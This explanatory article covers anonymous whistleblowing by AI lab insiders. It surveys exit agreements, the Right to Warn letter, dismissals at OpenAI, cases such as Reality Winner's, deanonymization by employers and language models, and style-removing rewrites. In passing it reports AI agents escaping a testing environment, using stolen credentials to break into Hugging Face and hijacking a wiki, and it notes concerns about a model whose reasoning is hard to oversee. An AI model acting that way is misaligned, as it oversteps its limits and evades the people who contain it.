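# How AI lab insiders can report dangers without being identified or punished

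## What do AI insiders know, and what happens when they report it?

Whistleblowing is passing inside knowledge of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. In the AI industry, the people with that knowledge are mostly *insiders*, meaning current or former employees, contractors and hired testers who know things about a company's models or conduct that the public does not. Some of the testers are *red-teamers*, who test a model by trying to make it behave dangerously. An insider reports to a *receiver*, such as a company hotline, a regulator, a lawyer or a journalist. *Retaliation* is any harm done because someone reported, such as dismissal, the loss of company shares, a lawsuit or blacklisting by other employers.

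Insiders can try to avoid retaliation by staying anonymous, and engineers, lawyers and police forces have developed many ways to help them, from telephone tip lines to cryptography. With all of these methods, the details that let a receiver check a warning also narrow down who could have written it to a few people. Leaving those details out makes the warning safe to send but gives the receiver little to act on.

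### What insiders see first

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. At the time, the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

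AI lab staff see the raw results of safety evaluations, while the public sees only what the company chooses to publish. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped create a model can recognise its risks. Staff also know when a test did not happen. Former OpenAI employees, for example, have alleged that the company released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. Staff also see design choices early. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether technical changes to its Astra model would make the model's reasoning harder to oversee. The engineers who made those changes could have raised that question long before release.

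Insiders are also the first to learn of security lapses and accidents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo on how poorly the company guarded its models against espionage and, after a major security incident, shared it with the board. By his own account, relayed by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department responded with an official warning. More recently, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company apparently knew for months and disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed the incident. Senator Blumenthal's office also asked about this, noting the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI had known by June.

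Some of what insiders see breaks the law, and some of it is dangerous but lawful. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical case in which a company trains a new model that beats its rivals. A routine internal evaluation shows that, with a bit of jailbreaking (wording requests to get past a model's safeguards), the model will plan and execute cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get round, and misdescribes the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the company's conduct is illegal. When they wrote in mid-2025, California's whistleblower statute, the most important one for staff at the leading companies, covered only reports of lawbreaking.

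Someone who warns of a lawful danger has less legal protection than someone who reports lawbreaking if the employer finds out, and so has more reason to stay anonymous. The warning probably also has to include more detail. An accusation of fraud can point to a rule and a false statement, but a claim that a model is too dangerous to release has to persuade by its technical content, which can reveal who wrote it.

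### One engineer, six suspects

In the same hypothetical, with invented numbers, the company has 3,000 staff. Forty of them can open the file with the cyberattack results, and six ran the test. One of the six, an engineer, decides to tell a regulator.

If the engineer phones, gives a name and asks the official to keep it secret, this is a *confidential report*, meaning that the receiver knows who made it and agrees not to tell. If the engineer writes without giving a name and the regulator has no other way of knowing it, this is an *anonymous report*. Although people use the two terms interchangeably, a confidential reporter depends on the receiver's honesty, the security of its records and its ability to refuse a demand for the name. An anonymous reporter doesn't depend on any of these, but the official may find it hard to ask a follow-up question or judge whether the writer is in a position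 to know.

The *anonymity set* is the group of people who could, on the evidence available, have made a given report. Suppose the engineer writes only that the new model is more dangerous than the company admits. Any of the 3,000 could have written that, as could many outsiders who were guessing. If the engineer adds that an internal test showed the model carrying out cyberattacks, the set falls to the forty with access to the file. Quoting the jailbreak that worked reduces it to the six who ran the test, and a remark such as "I objected to this at Tuesday's meeting" may reduce it to one. Nearly every added detail also gives the regulator something to verify. The size of the set also depends on who is looking, since the employer has the list of people with access and the regulator does not.

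*Metadata* is data about a message other than its content, such as who sent it, when, how large it was, and from what device. An employer that never reads the engineer's message may still learn that one of the six sent a large file to an outside address at 11:40 p.m.

Finally, *plausible deniability* is the reporter's ability to point to a credible innocent explanation for whatever the employer observes. An engineer whose job involves opening the results file every Monday can explain a log showing that they did so, but the same log would look suspicious if they had never opened the file before. Deniability is useful but limited, because an employer does not need proof to stop trusting somebody. With only six suspects, it could move all six to other work.

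### The 2024 exit agreements and the Right to Warn

The modern argument about AI whistleblowers began in May 2024, when the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees (quoted in Willison 2024). Those who signed could never criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed. Bullock and Arnold note that the ban on criticism extended to facts that were already public. Employees who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (company shares they had already earned), which Piper said was likely worth millions of dollars. Gizmodo reported that some employees had a week to decide.

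Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He conceded that the provision should never have been in any document, called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and said he had not known about it. The blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* covers both his apology and Piper's reporting. Vox then obtained documents showing that Altman and other executives had reportedly signed some of the equity provisions. Gizmodo observed that this complicates his claim of ignorance, although he could have signed without reading the clause. OpenAI later released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms, under which they had promised not to criticise the company.

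A few weeks later, in the Right to Warn letter, Hilton and colleagues asked companies for four commitments. The first was to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to use people's shares to punish such criticism. The second was to set up a "verifiably anonymous process" by which current and former staff could reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The third was to support a culture of open criticism, within the limits of trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signers accepted that, once a proper anonymous process existed, people should try it before going public.

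Their signatures are a small piece of evidence about who feels able to speak. Seven of the thirteen signed by name. Six of the eight who had left their companies did so, but only one of the five still employed did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The answer may well have been sincere, but it did not meet the request. The signers wanted a channel that led outside the company as well as to its board. They also wanted anonymity that the person reporting could verify, and users of a hotline that a company describes as anonymous have to trust the company on that point.

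### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to investigate. METR worked with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and they had six days inside the company.

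Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR's investigation. Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's own inquiry into the hack. Jasmine Wang was a program manager who, according to all three, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety can catch up. On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

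Their explanations differ. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in the exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI told Wang the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She answered that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three denied being the source for a September article in *The Information* about the difficulty of monitoring Astra. A leak puts everyone who could have been the source under suspicion, including people who had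 nothing to do with it.

OpenAI denies retaliating. It attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust" and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the fullest version of its case. The company told NPR that each employee had broken policy more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

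Outsiders cannot settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI has not disclosed what it found, and the researchers have only verbal explanations to dispute. The phrase "went beyond" does not rule out that contact with METR was part of the case. It is equally possible that three people in sensitive posts broke rules that any employer would enforce. Wang took the case to mean that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next", and colleagues may become more careful even if they are not sure she is right.

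Anonymity would not have helped Korbak much, because his contact with METR was open and part of his job. By his account, the dispute was over how he handled that contact. Nolan, citing Bullock, adds that whistleblower law probably does not cover disclosures to a private evaluator. Insiders who work with outside testers are therefore exposed, because their company permits them to talk but the limits of that permission are unclear.

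### The protest at Google DeepMind

Gagging clauses became an issue again in November 2026, this time in London at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that two researchers had resigned in October over the company's military work, which prompted UK colleagues to check their own contracts. They found a non-disparagement clause with no end date. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the *Washington Post*'s original report, says that dozens joined an internal discussion group about the clause and some drew comparisons with Orwell's *1984*. Staff petitioned their managers to remove the clause.

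Google told the *Post* that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the agreement against people after they leave. It has removed the clause from new contracts but not from old ones. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes an anonymous employee's reply: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

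One former employee's experience suggests how the intimidation works. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned on October 20 over Google's contracts with the Israeli and US governments. She had always been prepared for dismissal, but the risk of "being sued by Google is different", she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. She spoke out anyway, before a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not use the clause against former employees who criticise it. Her complaint was about military use, but the clause would also have covered a complaint about a hidden test result. The assurance, as reported, covers people who have left. Current employees have a petition, but their contracts still contain the clause.

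### Thirty earlier cases

A handful of disputes at two companies cannot show how reporting usually turns out. The best attempt to find out with AI in mind is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker drew thirty cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that works with whistleblowers, and one on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span fifteen industries, most often intelligence and energy. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, going through interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields on the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what followed.

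Employers or others retaliated against 17 to 20 of the 30 whistleblowers (57–67%). The low end of each range counts cases the sources left unclear as "no", and the high end counts them as "yes". Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% of the whistleblowers and improved those of 17–30%. At least 90% were employees of the organisation at fault.

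Half made their first report internally, but by the last report at least 83% had gone to someone outside. Beri and Baker take this as a sign that whistleblowing is a drawn-out process with many failed attempts, and other research also finds that people move from internal to external reporting. This pattern makes it harder to stay anonymous. Someone who raised a problem with a manager in March, by name, is the obvious suspect when a regulator receives an anonymous letter about the same problem in June, and in the engineer's case the anonymity set would already be one before the letter was written.

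Only four of the thirty (13%) sought anonymity: Chelsea Manning, Reality Winner, the source of the Panama Papers, and Thomas Tamm, whose name *New York Times* reporters kept secret. All four were anonymous at first, but Manning and Winner were later identified.

It would be a mistake to conclude that few whistleblowers want to hide. Beri and Baker themselves put the low figure down largely to their sampling, because an anonymous case is less likely to become famous and a famous case is the only kind on their lists. A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. Let *p* be the true share of whistleblowers who report anonymously, and let *r* be an anonymous reporter's chance of getting onto such a list relative to that of a named one. The share of anonymous cases on the list is then

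*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

If half of all whistleblowers were anonymous (*p* = 0.5) and each had one-seventh of a named whistleblower's chance of becoming notable (*r* = 1/7), 12.5% of the people on the list would be anonymous, close to the 13% Beri and Baker found. These inputs are made up, and they show only that 13% on a list of notable whistleblowers is compatible with a much higher share among all whistleblowers.

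The same filter distorts the other numbers. Two exposures out of four may overstate the risk to anonymity, because exposure helps make a case famous, while a source who was never found and whose report led to a quiet correction is unlikely to be listed. The retaliation figure may also be too high, since a dismissal is more newsworthy than thanks. Beri and Baker had only successful reports, so their data leave out people who reported in vain or kept silent.

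Sampling is only part of the explanation. Beri and Baker think many whistleblowers were too distressed to plan well. Some may have wanted credit, or to clear their names. A few may have reasoned that publicity would protect them, because a sudden dismissal would look like retaliation once the public knew who had reported.

### Employers and hostile actors

So far, insiders who report dangers have had to hide from their employer. The employer has the most obvious motive to retaliate, and it can most easily find out who spoke because it knows who had access to what and who has complained before. It also controls the insider's salary, shares and references. Beri and Baker note that the AI industry is relatively tight-knit, so a reputation for disloyalty can follow someone to the next job.

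The other party is the *hostile actor*, meaning a spy, criminal or other outsider who would misuse a report's content or the reporter's identity. Bullock and Arnold's list of things worth reporting includes any security hole that would let foreign countries or other bad actors steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An attacker could use a good report of such a hole to find it. The reporter's name is also useful to a spy, because it identifies someone with access to unreleased models and a grievance against the company that owns them. Violent threats are rarer, but four of Beri and Baker's thirty whistleblowers received death threats, and three of those four worked for private companies.

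A hostile actor usually has no staff list or access log to identify the insider with, and may find it easier to attack whoever receives the report. Protecting an insider from the employer can therefore increase the risk from hostile actors. If an engineer gives a regulator their name and the exact jailbreak, and the regulator keeps a promise of confidentiality, the employer learns nothing, but a thief who breaks into the regulator's files gets both the name and the jailbreak.

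## How can an employer work out who reported?

An employer looking for a source rarely has to break into anything, because it owns the laptops, email accounts, file servers and door badges. Security engineers start with a *threat model*, which describes who the adversary is, what they want and what they can see. Here, the main adversary is an employer trying to identify the source. It can search every system it runs, question its staff, and compare what it finds with whatever it can see of the report. It normally cannot search an insider's home computer or force a journalist to talk without going to court.

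An employer may see all, some or none of the report. A newspaper may print a leaked memo in full, while a regulator's letter may reveal only the report's subject. An unexplained inspection may only make managers suspect that someone has talked.

### What the employer can check

Company laptops and phones usually run software that records which sites people visit, which files they copy and what they print. An insider's own phone reveals less, but if it uses the office wi-fi, the network still records which service it contacted and when. Tor hides some of this by concealing which sites a computer connects to, but using it at the office may itself attract attention. Someone who writes at home on their own computer avoids most of this monitoring.

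Document logs are harder to avoid, since the insider often had to open a file to learn what was in it. Shared drives typically record who opened, downloaded or printed a document, so a company can work out months later who had seen a test result. The insider is easiest to identify when only a few people had opened the file.

An employer may be able to trace a leaked document through marks in the copy. Many colour laser printers add a faint pattern of yellow dots that encodes the printer's serial number and the time. A company can also give each reader a slightly different version of a memo, with a reworded sentence or a changed figure, and see which version turns up in the press. Retyping the memo removes the dots but keeps the changes to the text. Not sending the document is safer, but then the receiver loses the best evidence that the report is true.

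Timing also reduces the number of suspects. If a report arrives the morning after a heated meeting, the employer will suspect the people who attended. Investigators can also check who downloaded an unusual number of files before the report arrived. An insider can wait a few weeks to make the connection less obvious, but a warning about an imminent model release is of little use after the release.

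An employer who sees a report may be able to work out who wrote it from the text alone, even if the channel used to send it left no trace on any device. Its style may resemble one employee's emails, and only a handful of people may know the facts in it.

### The six people who printed an NSA report

Reality Winner was a contractor at a US government facility in Georgia. On about 9 May 2017 she printed a top-secret intelligence report, and a few days later she mailed it to a news outlet. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), by the FBI agent on the case, describes the search for her.

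On 30 May the outlet contacted the agency that had written the report, told it about a forthcoming story and gave it a copy of the document. Staff at the agency noticed that the pages looked creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out. They found that six people had printed the report. They then examined those six people's desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. The FBI heard about the leak on 1 June. Two days later an FBI agent spoke to Winner at her home, and she admitted printing and posting the report.

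The emails had no apparent connection with the leak. BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* notes that investigators described them as a request for a podcast transcript and a reply confirming it. Many people in a workforce of thousands will have written to a news site about something harmless, but one such exchange was enough to single her out among six suspects. Any of the other five could have written to the outlet from a personal account without the audit finding it.

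The outlet was The Intercept, which published its story on 5 June, after the FBI had spoken to Winner. In The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017), its editors wrote that the document had reached them "completely anonymously" and warned that the government's court papers contained unproven assertions. The affidavit gives one side's account, since it was written to obtain an arrest warrant, but the admission Garrick recorded supports its central claim.

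Winner's report was therefore anonymous in the strict sense, because the journalists who received it had no name to give away. Journalists have good reasons to check a leaked paper with the organisation that wrote it, but the copy they gave the agency showed the creases in the document. Garrick doesn't mention hidden printer marks, and the agency didn't need them to identify Winner.

### The letter from "John Q. Public"

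Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter, even though banks in Britain already had rules to protect whistleblowers. Two UK regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), later investigated him. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) gives a detailed chronology.

In June 2016 a Barclays board member received a letter criticising the recruitment of a senior employee and Staley's role in dealing with earlier concerns about that person at a previous employer. The writer signed as "John Q. Public" and claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. Three days later a similar letter reached the bank's New York office from people who said they were Barclays employees. Staley thought the same people had probably written both. He did not try to trace who wrote the second letter because it might count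 as whistleblowing under the bank's policy, which then covered only employees. On 28 June he asked the bank's security team to identify who wrote the first.

Senior colleagues told Staley the next day to stop, and he did. On 8 July the compliance department told him by phone that the recruitment allegations appeared to be unsubstantiated. He wrongly took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, and three days later he told security that he had clearance to resume. A Barclays employee in the US sought help from outside contacts, who traced the postage on the envelope to a date, time, place and price. Security then tried and failed to get video of the purchase. On 3 August it told Staley that it could not identify the author.

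A paper letter leaves no computer logs, but the investigators used the envelope to trace it to a particular counter at a particular time. If they had obtained the video, the writer would have stayed anonymous only if nobody at Barclays recognised them. If the author was an employee posing as a shareholder to widen the pool of possible authors, the pose also led Staley to think the policy didn't cover the letter. The FCA has pointed out that the regulators' rules did not extend protection to reports from "any person" until that September.

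The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) found that Staley had a conflict of interest and had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. The two regulators fined him £642,430 in total, after a 30% discount for settling early. The Bank of England announced that Barclays would also have to report every year, until the end of 2020, any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. These penalties may deter other executives, but they came almost two years after the search, and Barclays' board learned of the search only in early 2017. Until then, the letter's author was protected only by the bank's policy, and the man the letter complained about could instruct the security team.

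### Leak investigations at OpenAI

Among AI companies, OpenAI has received the most press attention for its searches for leakers. In 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking after an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Researchers*, which cites *The Information*. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner had earlier sent the board a memo warning about poor security, but an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the memo was connected with his dismissal, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI messaging system hacked*. The company has also advertised for investigators to detect insider threats by "correlating data from various sources", as quoted in MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*.

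OpenAI reportedly uses a customised version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. When a news story about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the chatbot, which can search internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. It finds files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* bases this account on a single anonymous source quoted by *The Information*, and it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. If this description is right, the tool does in one step what the agency's staff did in the Winner case. It can also work from a paraphrase, because it searches for the information rather than the exact wording, so an insider who never sends a document can still appear on its list.

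The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang in autumn 2026 are harder to interpret as a leak investigation because OpenAI has not described how it gathered its evidence against them. Chan reports that the three researchers' letter describes Balesni carefully removing sensitive details from material before sharing it. Even if that is accurate, removing those details does not help someone whose employer objects to the contact itself.

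### From twelve suspects to one

An employer can combine several weak clues into strong evidence of who reported. Suppose twelve people at an AI company know about a dangerous test result, and a newspaper prints an anonymous account of it. Without other evidence, each of the twelve has a one-in-twelve chance of being the source.

The company compares the account with the twelve people's emails. The style is 20 times as likely if one engineer wrote it as if any one of the others did. The engineer now counts for 20 and the other eleven for 1 each, so the probability that the engineer is the source rises to 20/31, or about 65%. The company then checks the access logs for a figure quoted in the account. Only three of the twelve, including the engineer, had opened the file that contains it. Ruling out the other nine raises the probability to 20/22, or about 91%.

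In general, if *n* people could have written the report and the remaining evidence favours one of them by *L* to 1, the probability that this person wrote it is

*L* / (*L* + *n* − 1).

From the logs alone, the probability that the engineer was the reporter would have been 33%. By the same formula, with style evidence favoring the engineer by 20 to 1, the probability falls to 10% only if 181 people could equally well have written the account, and few dangerous test results have that many readers.

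A company that trusts the 91% could easily be wrong. The calculation starts by treating all twelve people as equally likely sources, whereas managers will first suspect whoever objected in a meeting. It also treats the two clues as independent. If the three people who opened the file work on the same team and share its vocabulary, the style comparison separates them less well than 20 to 1. And it assumes that the source is among the twelve. If a thirteenth person heard about the result over lunch, the company could be 91% sure of somebody who had done nothing. Even if every assumption held, one in eleven such accusations would be wrong. A criminal court should not convict on those odds, but a manager might well act on them when deciding whom to leave off the next project.

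### What language models add

Comparing an anonymous text with everything a suspect has written used to take a skilled person hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can cheaply identify people from their online posts. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and asked an AI agent with web search to work out who the person was. The agent identified 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of its guesses were right. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

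The researchers also tried the agent on 33 interviews in which scientists talked about their past research. These came from 125 partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published about scientists' use of AI. The agent correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists, as far as the researchers could judge by hand, and gave two names that did not fit. In the other 22 cases it refused or made no guess.

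The Hacker News figure is almost certainly too high for people who are trying to hide. The researchers could check an answer only if the user had revealed their identity, and someone who links to their LinkedIn page has little reason to avoid mentioning a former employer or home town. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They argue that it inflates the share of people the agent finds but not the reliability of its guesses, since an agent that abstains when the evidence is weak should also abstain on more careful writers. That is plausible, but they could not test it on careful writers. The agent would also have less text to work with if an insider sent a single page than it has for a forum user with years of comments.

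People were much easier to find when they had shared more detail. In a separate test, the researchers took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two profiles, and tried to match the profiles. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users with one film in common between their profiles and 48% of those with ten or more. A larger pool of candidates gave only limited protection. When the researchers matched LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced the share found from 68% to 55%.

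An employer has an easier task than the one Lermen and colleagues set their agent. It may have only a dozen candidates instead of the whole internet, it can be fairly sure that the author is among them, and it has years of their emails and chat messages. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested how much such advantages matter, using news articles. The agent had to identify one journalist's articles in a set where half were by other people. A perfect score on this task was 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. The agent scored 0.67 with ten samples of the journalist's writing and 0.83 with 500, with most of the gain coming from the first 300. When it had to tell ten target journalists apart, its score fell to 0.36, even with 500 samples from each.

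The same experiments suggest that hostile actors are at a disadvantage because they have no archive of staff writing. When Zhang and Zhang's agent had to search the web for possible authors, its list of 20 included the right one only 1.2% of the time. When it could use a prepared database of writers and their articles, that rose to 78%. A foreign intelligence service that reads an anonymous warning in a newspaper is closer to the agent searching the web, unless it has also stolen the company's email.

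### Removing style with AI

Language models can also rewrite a report so that it no longer sounds like its author. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, September 2026) reports what may be the best results so far. A model reads five samples of someone's writing, describes the person's habits of tone, vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length, and then rewrites new texts without those habits. When a classifier trained on the original writing tried to recognise who wrote the rewritten texts, its score, out of 100, fell from 66 to 26 for ten bloggers and from 77 to 21 for nine Google reviewers.

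An employer that suspects a report was rewritten can retrain its classifier on rewritten text. When Khan and colleagues did this with reviews, the classifier's score recovered to 35, less than half its original score but well above the roughly 11 expected from guessing among nine people.

Workplace emails are closer to the writing samples an AI company holds. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) used emails from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. A program that counts short sequences of letters and words identified the author of 94% of the original emails, and a neural network built to recognise style identified 71%. After an AI model rewrote the emails to sound clear and professional, these figures fell to 65% and 19%. Some of the first program's success came from signatures left in the emails, but rewriting still had a large effect after the researchers removed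 them. Correcting only grammar and spelling reduced accuracy much less. How well rewriting protects an insider therefore depends on which program the employer uses, and 65% accuracy among 20 people would be a serious threat.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) also found that a test based on style could match only 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to their original texts. But insiders cannot expect to stay anonymous and keep their own voice. According to *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), the same features that make a paraphrase sound like its author make the author identifiable.

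An insider at an AI company also has to choose the rewriting model carefully. Pasting a draft into their employer's own chatbot, which may be the obvious tool, would put the report on the employer's servers. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) used a model that ran offline on the writers' own equipment. Khan and colleagues got their results from a model with three billion parameters, which is small enough to run on many ordinary laptops, so an insider does not need a powerful commercial system.

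### Why rewriting cannot hide content

Malik and Awan also tested news stories by 25 Reuters journalists, each of whom always wrote about the same industry. Heavy rewriting reduced the neural network's accuracy in identifying the writer only from 71% to 70%, because the journalists were still easy to pick out by their subjects after their style had changed.

Specialists can also reveal who they are when they write about someone else's work. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) removed the reviewers' names from 298 peer reviews of scientific papers and tried to find each reviewer's own paper among several hundred in the same field. Their system put the right paper in its top ten 63.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% by chance. After AI had heavily rewritten the reviews, it still did so 49.7% of the time. Wang and Luo measured the evidence in bits, where one bit halves a list of equally likely candidates.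 Rewriting reduced the evidence from style from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but the evidence from content only from 1.12 to 1.09. The methods reviewers asked about and the comparisons they wanted to see often suggested what they worked on. A safety engineer who explains why a test was inadequate probably gives away their specialism in much the same way.

A more aggressive rewrite can remove some of the content, but that damages the warning. When Khan and colleagues tried a second model on the blog posts, it stayed closer to the original meaning than the first but left the classifier's score at 49, compared with 26 for the first. A regulator often needs rare technical terms and exact figures to check a claim, and a company would search its files for the same details.

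In the example of the twelve suspects, suppose that rewriting reduces the style evidence against the engineer from 20:1 to 2:1. Before the company checks its logs, the probability that the engineer reported is then 15% instead of 65%. But the company can still trace the quoted figure to the file that three people opened, which raises the probability to 50%. Removing every trace of the engineer's style would lower that only to 33%. If the engineer also leaves out the figure, all twelve remain suspects and the probability returns to 8%, but the regulator has one less fact to check.

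## What do anonymous tip lines protect?

An engineer who has removed the most revealing details from a warning still has to send it to someone. The most obvious place is a *tip line*, a phone, web or email channel that takes reports from people whether or not they give their names. Many companies and regulators run one. A well-built tip line hides the sender's name and connection data from whoever reads the report. But it passes on the content unchanged, and in a small team that may be enough to identify the sender.

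### From web form to case file

Suppose an engineer and five colleagues tested whether a model could carry out cyberattacks. At home, the engineer opens the tip line's web page and fills in a form that asks for what happened, when, and perhaps who else knows about it. The name field is optional. On a phone line, an operator asks the same questions and types up the answers.

When the engineer submits the form, the system issues a case number and a passcode. The engineer can use them to open a mailbox on the site, read an investigator's questions and reply without giving a name. Anyone who loses the passcode has to start again, because nobody knows where to send a reminder. Investigators often can't get further facts they need, because many people never return to the system. At the typical organisation in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers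 employers' reporting systems, the sender returned after only 31% of anonymous reports.

Someone on the receiving side sorts each complaint by type, checks that it won't go to anyone accused in it, and chooses an investigator. The investigator may consult lawyers, managers and technical experts, and any of these people might recognise the events described.

The line can also collect metadata. A web server normally receives each visitor's network address and the time of the visit, a phone system may receive the caller's number, and an attached document can contain its author's name. The operator can delete this information or withhold it from investigators, but the person reporting cannot check whether it has done so.

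It therefore matters who runs the line. If a company runs its own, its staff control both the server records and the investigation. A hired vendor can keep the connection data on its own servers and give the company only the text. This protects the insider better, but the vendor works for the employer, under a contract the insider has probably never seen. A regulator's line keeps both the text and the connection data from the employer, at least until the regulator starts questioning the company.

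### OpenAI's Integrity Line

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, lets staff use the company's Integrity Line by voice or in writing without giving a name. The Compliance team manages the line and can use it to send questions to an anonymous reporter. The team may also suggest a meeting, which the reporter can decline. OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity".

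That promise covers only data the line collects, not data collected by OpenAI's own laptops and networks. One link in the document is an internal shortcut, "go/integrity", and a click on it would probably pass through a server OpenAI controls.

OpenAI handles a report differently depending on whether Compliance treats it as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and assigns it to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. An investigator collects documents, interviews people, and takes the findings to HR and then to a manager, who agrees on the outcome. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. It warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

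When someone reports a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts review whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the decision met that standard, or pass the matter to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says that this review is not a formal investigation. It will tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but sets no deadline.

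This division makes some sense, because two competent engineers can disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough without either having broken a rule. But the categories overlap. OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its policy on dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An insider who sees a skipped test usually cannot know whether anyone skipped it on purpose.

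The experts who review a safety concern may be close colleagues of the engineer who raised it. OpenAI limits access to reports to people who need to know, but the people best able to judge a cyberattack test are likely to include those who ran it or their coworkers. OpenAI also counts media leaks and other unauthorised disclosures as misconduct, so its Security staff may both investigate misconduct reports and search for leakers. OpenAI prohibits retaliation and says that staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company.

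OpenAI gives contractors different instructions, asking them to report to their primary employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. If a hired red-teamer does this, a second company may learn of the complaint.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic lists three channels for its staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous line for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its AI safety commitments. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* noted that Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy but planned to share more soon.

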